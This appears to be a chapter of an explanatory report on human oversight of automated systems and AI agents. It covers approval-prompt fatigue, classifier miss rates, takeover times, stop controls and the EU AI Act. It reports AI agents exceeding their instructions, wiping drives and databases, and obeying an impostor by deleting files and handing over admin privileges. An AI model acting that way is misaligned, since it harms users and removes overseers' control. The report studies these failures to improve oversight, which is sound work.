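With 1,053 testers, chance is a minor concern (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11.5% to 15.7%). The larger concern is that the study may not resemble ordinary use. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people probably look harder at a command that could delete their own work. But people might also be more careful than usual when they know they're being evaluated. The product's developer also published the study to support a change it was making.

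Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages could also be misleading if the safety systems flag sessions in one mode more readily than in the other.

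The classifier also makes mistakes. In tests Anthropic reported in the earlier post, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, these rates would give about five false alarms for each true one. The classifier is useful largely because its false-alarm rate is low. But in the same post, Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

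*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides an independent comparison. People who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action, on average, approved 40% of these 7. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, though the tasks were very different. Yan's prompts were few and written in plain language, and more than a third concerned something the user hadn't requested. Some of the approvals were also fairly harmless. For example, 88% of people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

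In another of Yan's groups, a model automatically allowed eight acceptable actions and asked people about the other ten. Seven of those ten went beyond the task, yet people approved 46% of the seven. This suggests that people approve many unrequested actions for reasons other than tiredness. It doesn't show that cutting the number of prompts is useless, because even the full eighteen may be too few to cause much fatigue.

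### Switching the prompts off

Many users of coding agents set them to skip some approval prompts. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the last two percentages are of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users with a rule this broad was either about 48% or about 24%.

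A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point either turned on that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users of AI agents chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts.

A broad auto-approval rule hides even the alarming prompts that a developer might notice while skimming. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including cases where an agent wiped an entire drive. Automatic approval was among the causes in 80 of them. People report accidents and not uneventful sessions, so the count doesn't measure how risky it is to switch prompts off. Zhong and colleagues think users accept the risk because the alternative is to answer hundreds of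 prompts in a session.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Many developers who say they carefully review a coding agent's code still often approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, reading passwords and other secrets, and connecting to outside services. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference could easily be due to chance.

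Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For most types of action, developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others did. Some developers may instead rely on watching the agent and interrupting it.

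The developers were reporting their own habits, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. The survey asked about types of action, not particular mistakes, so the 61% isn't an error rate. Still, given that figure, a manager can't assume that someone who reviews code carefully also checks what the agent does. Developers can reread code later, but an action such as reading a secret file may leave no trace in the project. Only 20% of the developers kept a log of their agent's actions or audited them.

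People may also overstate how carefully they read prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. In Anthropic's test, 13.6% of testers stopped the planted prompt, many fewer than one would expect if nearly half had read it carefully. The two groups did different things in different settings, but the gap is large. A third of the practitioners did admit that they had become less careful over time.

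### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Reading a prompt carefully helps only if it contains the information needed for the decision. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative form in use. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in setup.py. The user can't tell from the prompt whether that code installs a program or deletes a folder. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports.

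If most prompts don't contain enough information to judge the action, reading them rarely changes the decision. This may help explain why people get into the habit of not reading, and stop before they reach a prompt that would change their decision. A lack of information can't excuse Anthropic's testers, because the planted command was clearly dangerous.

Sometimes even the exact command doesn't show whether an action is dangerous, because that depends on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice data.

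The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Everyone made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
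| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the combined effect seemed to help further, but with so few volunteers the gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. Stating the effect made no difference when the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps.

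The better prompts took about twice as long to answer as the short description, a delay that is minor over 12 decisions but adds up over hundreds. People who saw them also turned down slightly more legitimate requests. Because half of the requests were unsafe, the volunteers had good reason to keep reading. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, as they usually are in practice.

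## Regaining awareness and control in time

An overseer who notices a fault can still run out of time to correct it. Most automated systems keep running while the overseer thinks, unlike an AI agent that pauses at an approval prompt until somebody answers. A driver who suspects that an automated car has made a mistake, for example, has to understand the mistake, choose a response and carry it out before the car hits something.

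### Three levels of awareness

How much time an overseer needs depends largely on what they already know. In 1988, the human factors researcher Mica Endsley set out three levels of situation awareness: knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver at the first level sees someone with a bicycle near the road but has no reason yet to brake. At the second, the driver understands that this person is crossing, and at the third, predicts that the person will be in the car's lane in three seconds.

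People who drive by hand build up much of this knowledge by driving, since they can't steer well without working out what other road users are doing. Someone who only monitors can watch the road without doing this. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied the effect by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make decisions. When the program failed, people who had been relying on it were slower to make decisions, and this slowness was associated with low situation awareness. People lost less awareness if they had kept more control over the task.

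Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including poor vigilance and changes in the feedback people get from the system, and concluded that the most likely was the shift from active to passive processing of information. The link they found between awareness and speed is a correlation, so something else, such as lower effort, could have reduced both. Endsley also distinguishes two things an overseer must keep track of, the system and the automation that runs it. The officers of the Royal Majesty had lost track of both, since they did not know where the ship was or that the GPS had switched to dead reckoning.

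### More automation and harder takeovers

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more within a stage of the work or took over later stages, on a scale from gathering information to carrying out an action. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 would mean that an outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

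| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. The figures measure how consistent this pattern is, but not how large the gains and losses are. Five experiments found that more automation reduced awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. Onnasch and colleagues found no medium degree of automation that gave the benefits without the harm.

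The pattern was sharpest in six experiments that compared systems on either side of one boundary, between analysing information and choosing an action. There the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation in a way that helps them when they have to take over. That is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch was an author of both. (One was the life-support simulation in which students followed a wrong diagnosis.)

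Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Accident investigations avoid this problem because they describe real work, though they cover only the cases that ended badly.

### The time condition

An overseer can prevent harm only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(choose) + t(act) < t(harm)

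where t(harm) is the time from the first detectable sign of the fault to the harm. The time to act includes the system's own response, such as the seconds a car takes to stop after the driver brakes. It also assumes a stop control that works and permission to use it.

Good situation awareness shortens the time needed to understand a fault and choose a response, because a person who already understands the situation has less to work out. An alarm shortens only the time needed to notice the fault. For example, a fault might do harm after 10 seconds, while the overseer needs 3 seconds to notice it, 5 to understand it, 2 to choose a response and 2 to act. An alarm that cuts noticing to 1 second reduces the total from 12 seconds to 10, which is still too late.

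### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system still in development was driving at about 45 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

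| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have been expected to see her |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an emergency and, by design, held off braking for one second |
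| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start responding. The operator responded quickly, about a second after looking up, so nearly all of the delay was in noticing the pedestrian.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. They relied on the operator to intervene during that second, but the system gave no alert when the delay began. An alert at that point would probably have come too late to prevent the collision. The NTSB calculated that hard braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped the car in time, but that time had already passed. Harder braking could still have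 reduced the speed of the impact.

The operator was therefore a useful backup only if they detected the danger before the computer did. Uber told operators to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, which helps them react faster once they notice a hazard but doesn't help them notice it sooner. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, which made it hard to stay alert for a rare emergency. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight.

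The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing the operators.

### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers mostly in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself until it reaches something it can't handle, then signals the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a device or doing a visual task. They took less time when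 the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, or when the car alerted them with sound or vibration.

Some of this variation reflects what drivers choose to do. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues describe, the average takeover time also rose with the time available:

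| Time available | Average takeover time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, call the time left over the "takeover buffer". If the driver responds correctly, it is the difference between the two sides of the time condition. Drivers who have to hurry also tend to overreact, so the 3-second row does not show that they can safely take over in little more than a second. Takeover time ends with the first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake, which a driver can make without understanding the situation.

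A carmaker can't solve this just by asking drivers to take over much earlier. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that very long warning times add little safety, and that drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. Other reviews suggest that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds of warning, and that 10 is adequate.

Averages also hide the drivers most likely to crash. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times, and that the 129-study analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has the long right tail common in reaction times, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 2. About one driver in eight would need more than 5 seconds, and about one in 22 would need more than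 7. If a carmaker allowed only the average time, more than a third of drivers would need longer than they were given.

Real cars may give different results from simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the average in the experiments. But both sets of times start at a request or an obvious event, so they leave out the time an inattentive driver takes to notice a fault that the car hasn't detected, which was the main problem in Tempe.

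That omission matters most for partial automation, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on how much these systems distract drivers as mixed, with some studies reporting a marked increase in glances away from the road.

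### Air France 447

More time doesn't help if the overseer never works out what is wrong. On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The accident began when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), a report by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA. The autopilot disconnected while the captain was out of the cockpit on a rest break, leaving two copilots to fly by hand.

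| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot in the right seat took the controls and raised the nose |
| 11 s | The other copilot said, "we've lost the speeds" |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning began, and the flying copilot kept raising the nose |
| About 1 min | All three airspeed displays agreed again |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returned, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
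| 4 min 23 s | The recordings ended |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot normally recovers by lowering the nose. The copilots noticed a problem within seconds. They had lost their airspeed readings, and one of them saw that the aircraft was climbing and asked the other several times to descend. But the crew never connected the missing speeds with the procedure for that failure. They had much of the first level of situation awareness, perception, but not the second, comprehension.

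They also had less than the full four minutes before recovery became harder. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. The captain returned after the aircraft had stalled and had to work out what had happened from confusing instrument readings.

The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped around the time the captain returned, when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the flying copilot lowered the nose about half a minute later, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. A pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was making things worse.

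Automation bias explains little of this accident, since the autopilot had disconnected and the copilots knew it. Neither had training in flying by hand at high altitude, so loss of awareness wasn't the only problem. The accident shows why designers can't assume that a person regains control as soon as they take the controls.

### Agents that act in seconds and run for long periods

AI agents can leave an overseer too little time to intervene in two ways. A command that deletes files may finish in under a second, before anyone watching could read, understand and stop it. A mistaken plan may take half an hour to cause trouble, but the overseer may be working on something else and then have to reconstruct what the agent did before deciding how to intervene.

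Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

For an overseer who looks in at regular intervals, the time condition gives a simple estimate. Suppose they look every k minutes, recognise a fault whenever they see one, and then need r minutes to understand and stop it. If the fault does harm after h minutes, their chance of stopping it in time is

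(h − r) / k

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Someone who looks every 10 minutes and needs 2 minutes to respond has a 30% chance of stopping a fault that does harm after 5 minutes. They have no chance with one that does harm after 1 minute. Looking twice as often would raise the first figure to 60% but leave the second at zero.

Watching an agent is therefore a reasonable safeguard against slow or reversible errors. For fast, irreversible ones, someone has to review the command before it runs or restrict in advance what the agent can do. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface appeared irreversible (emailing a customer, for example). Most of those were presumably what the user wanted, but a single mistake can do serious damage. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite database erasures by an agent from the software company Replit as an example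 of a large-scale incident.

### What experienced users' interruptions show

Anthropic's data also show how people's supervision changes with practice. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

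Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That fits the data, and it would be a sensible way to catch errors that develop slowly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, commenting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruptions nearly doubled, but even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without one.

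The rise could have other causes. Users who approve each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. When they switch to automatic approval, some of those rejections may become interruptions, and the total number of interventions could even fall. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Experienced users may also be atypical. The auto-approval data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published its findings the following February had averaged about five a day.

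Most of the reasons Anthropic identified for interrupting an agent had little to do with preventing harm. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. An AI model assigned these reasons, and the categories don't show how serious any error was.

Judging whether supervision improved requires knowing how many serious errors occurred and how many of them users stopped in time. Suppose new users face a serious error in 2% of turns and stop it in 1% of turns, while experienced users, who take on harder tasks, face one in 6% and stop it in 2%. Experienced users would stop twice as many errors per turn, but only a third of the errors they faced, compared with half for new users. Anthropic's figures are compatible with this decline, but also with a large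 improvement.

A drop in interventions can be just as ambiguous. Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably needed less help, but it's unclear from the averages whether staff also missed more of the remaining errors.

An agent can also pause on its own, which gives the user as long as they need to understand the situation. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. These pauses also depend on the agent detecting its own uncertainty, so they offer little protection when it has confidently misunderstood the request.

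## Stop controls, authority and the law

An overseer who understands a fault in time still needs a way to stop the system and permission to use it. An escalator is about the easiest machine to stop, because anyone can see the danger, reach the red button and press it without permission. Yet in February 2026, riders at Davis station, near Boston, left an escalator running for more than twenty minutes with a man trapped at the bottom.

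*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator shortly before 5 a.m. and got caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, and about twenty minutes passed before anyone called for help. No rider pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

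In July, the same escalator trapped a second rider, and somebody pressed the stop button within about two minutes. By then the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and the death had been in the news. Either could have helped, or the second group of riders may have been more alert.

Publicizing stop controls also carries a risk of misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its escalator stop buttons because pranksters might press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

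### Four kinds of stop

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that stopping a machine depends on institutions as much as on a switch. He asks what people can stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts. The answers differ between four kinds of system.

| | How it stops | Who may stop it | What evidence justifies a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
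| Escalator | At once, and usually safely | Anyone present | A visible danger |
| Process plant, such as a refinery | In stages, because an abrupt stop can itself cause an accident | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Limits set in advance, such as a pressure reading |
| Railway | By coordinating trains that share a track | Passengers can raise an alarm, and drivers and controllers act on it | Signals defined in a rule book, which have to reach someone who can act |
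| AI agent | Often only in part, because a halt in one place can leave other parts running | The developer, the organisation using the agent and the infrastructure provider each control a part | Mostly the company's own judgement |

His cases suggest that a working stop needs a control that reaches every running part, a safe state to stop in, a person allowed to use the control, evidence that justifies using it, and a way to resume.

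AI agents are difficult to stop completely. Halting an agent does not cancel the tasks it has already scheduled or the instructions it has already sent to other systems. Whoever stops it also has to find and cancel each of these.

A train accident in Quebec shows why the safe state matters. In July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. This was a reasonable response to the fire, but it also cut off the brakes' air supply. The air gradually leaked out, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

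In a refinery, the person who notices a danger may not be allowed to stop the plant. US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Other employees have only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to guarantee that any employee can recommend a shutdown and that the operator in charge can order one.

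An AI agent can also obey the wrong person. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. It would make sense to let many people pause an agent, since a pause usually does little harm, but far fewer people should be able to make it delete files or hand over control.

A stop request also has to reach somebody who responds. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told the passengers that the message had got through. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

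Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train walked back and clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who set one off had to stop and then proceed cautiously, and if no further signal followed, had to treat its absence as a danger signal. People with automation bias instead take a system's silence as a sign that all is well.

Aviation has the best-developed procedure for resuming operation after a stop. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model in March 2019, before investigators had established the cause. The order let aircraft already in the air complete their next planned landing, and it set no date for a return to service. The agency lifted it in November 2020, after specifying corrections that airlines had to make to each aircraft before it flew again. Perez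 finds no similar procedure in the rules on AI. Without one, an overseer who stops an AI system can't say what restarting it would require, which is a reason to hesitate before stopping it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents, and he resolved their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance. He then excluded the cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm. In about 80% of the remaining 1,213, nothing stopped the system.

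| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company or other private organisation | 76 |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system, in real time | 32 |

A stop that prevents harm is less likely to make the news, so it's less likely to enter the database. The 80% figure is therefore not the share of all AI faults that people fail to stop.

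A stop is also hard to distinguish from a response that came too late. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its testing programme after the Tempe crash as a stop, although the pedestrian was already dead. He doesn't count a shopping mall's decision to take its security robots off patrol within days of one colliding with a small child. Some of the 241 stops therefore ended a deployment without interrupting the harm that prompted them. The 32 real-time cut-offs, fewer than 3% of the incidents, come closest to interrupt capacity in the full sense.

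The models also classified incidents by whether a stop had been available, meaning that somebody could have pressed a switch or used a legal power. By this count, a stop was available in 580 incidents and used in 238 of them (41%). In the other 633, a stop was possible but either the technology or the legal authority for it was missing. Usually the technology was missing when the harm was physical, and the legal authority was missing when the harm was economic, social or informational.

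These judgements are rough. The two models agreed on whether a stop was available in only about 60% of incidents. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The legal share also depends on his decision to class deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, although he notes that technology can't reliably screen for them either.

### Interventions that let work resume

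An emergency stop is often more than the situation needs. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes interventions that change what an automated system does for a limited time and then let it carry on. The main example is a car that parks itself. A driver who sees a group of small children approaching can pause the car until they have passed. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, the driver can take the wheel for a moment or tell the car to keep further from obstacles this time. A manager can also change the quantity in an order that warehouse software has placed without switching off the software.

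Cheap interventions let people act on weaker evidence. Suppose C is the cost of a needless intervention and L is the loss that a justified one prevents. On average, intervening is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above

C / (C + L)

If a fault would cost 1,000 and a needless emergency stop costs 200, an overseer should stop the system when the chance of a fault is above about 17%. If a pause would prevent the same loss and a needless one costs only 2, pausing is worthwhile above about 0.2%. An overseer who sees a 5% chance of a fault and has only an emergency stop must either ignore the suspicion or investigate while the system runs. With a pause button, the overseer can investigate while the system is paused. This works for an AI agent that does nothing while paused, but not for an aircraft in flight, which can't be paused.

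Herrmann wants systems to resume automatically after a set time or event, so that users can't forget to switch them back on. That suits a car waiting for children to pass. It is riskier when somebody has paused the system because they suspect a fault, since the fault could return before they have finished checking. In that case, the system should stay paused until a person restarts it.

He also argues that intervention should be the exception. If users repeatedly have to correct a system, the organisation should reconfigure or replace it.

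Toyota expects its factory workers to interrupt production when they notice a defect. The worker pulls a cord beside the assembly line to call a team leader. The line stops only if the leader can't resolve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area.

The worker doesn't need to be certain, because pulling the cord first brings somebody to help. The worker also doesn't have to decide alone to halt the factory. If nobody responds, the line stops, so a missing reply leads to caution, as it did on the Metropolitan Railway. The arrangement depends on having enough team leaders to respond quickly and on managers who don't punish people for false alarms. It also helps that a half-built car can wait safely.

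### Targets and workload

Giving someone the authority to stop a system achieves little if the downsides of using it are too great for them. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around if their approach is unstable. According to Flight Safety Foundation research cited by Perez, they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. These pilots are trained, and they have a working control, clear authority and a rule requiring them to use it. They may often be right that they can still land safely, but an airline can't count on a safeguard that its pilots use so rarely.

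Throughput targets can discourage stopping even if no manager forbids it. In the example above, the ideal overseer uses the emergency stop when the chance of a fault is over 17%. Suppose the company judges overseers on output, so that they feel the full 200 cost of a needless stop but only a tenth of the 1,000 loss from a fault. They will wait until the chance of a fault is above 67%. A manager who wants them to stop sooner can choose not to count the lost output against them when they stop the system in good faith.

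Workload has a similar effect. An overseer who has to handle 200 alerts in an eight-hour shift has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. Spending ten minutes on one suspicious case uses the time for about four alerts, so the overseer has a reason to dismiss a doubt they would otherwise pursue.

### Patriot and AEGIS

Training and default settings also affect how people use their authority. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot missile defence system with the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire on a threat without human input, although a person can halt the attack. The Army and Navy have run the two systems very differently.

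The Army preferred speed, and its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said its training relied on rote drills instead of judgement. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was not in automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. That person had the authority to refuse, but the Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system.

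The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several sailors helped identify each radar contact, and training materials warned them that the equipment could fail. Yet in 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and the crew had been warned of a possible attack that weekend.

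The Patriot crews accepted wrong output, while the Vincennes crew had correct output and failed to use it. These cases can't show which policy is safer, because they leave out the many times each system and its crew made the right decision. They do show that knowing people have the formal power to halt an attack does little to predict how they will use it, particularly when they have very little time.

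The services also had to decide what a crew should do when evidence was missing. A 1991 Navy training manual told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it didn't send the correct identification signal. The Metropolitan Railway's drivers, by contrast, treated a missing signal as a reason to stop. A ship under attack may not be able to wait, but the Navy's rule put much of the risk on any friendly or civilian aircraft whose signal failed.

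### Blame without control

When an automated system does harm, people often blame whoever was supervising it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447.

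Perez cites a related argument by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. They warn that designers have an incentive to keep a person in the loop, even if that person has no effective control, because the person can absorb liability.

The Tempe crash only partly fits this account. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, whose own decisions contributed to the crash, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But an operator who was watching the road would probably have had time to respond. Elish's argument is strongest when even an attentive operator could not have prevented the harm.

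Blaming overseers may not make them more careful. The pilots whom Mosier and colleagues held accountable did not make significantly fewer errors. An organisation that blames the operator may also leave in place the staffing and design that contributed to the accident, so the next operator will have the same difficulty.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit decisions and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

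- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This covers most of the steps from noticing a fault to stopping it. Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest safeguard on the list, since Skitka's students made many commission errors even after learning about them. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 journal article, argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the organisation using the system decides how many cases each overseer handles.

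The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also weakened the AI Act's training requirement. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now requires them only to take measures to support its development.

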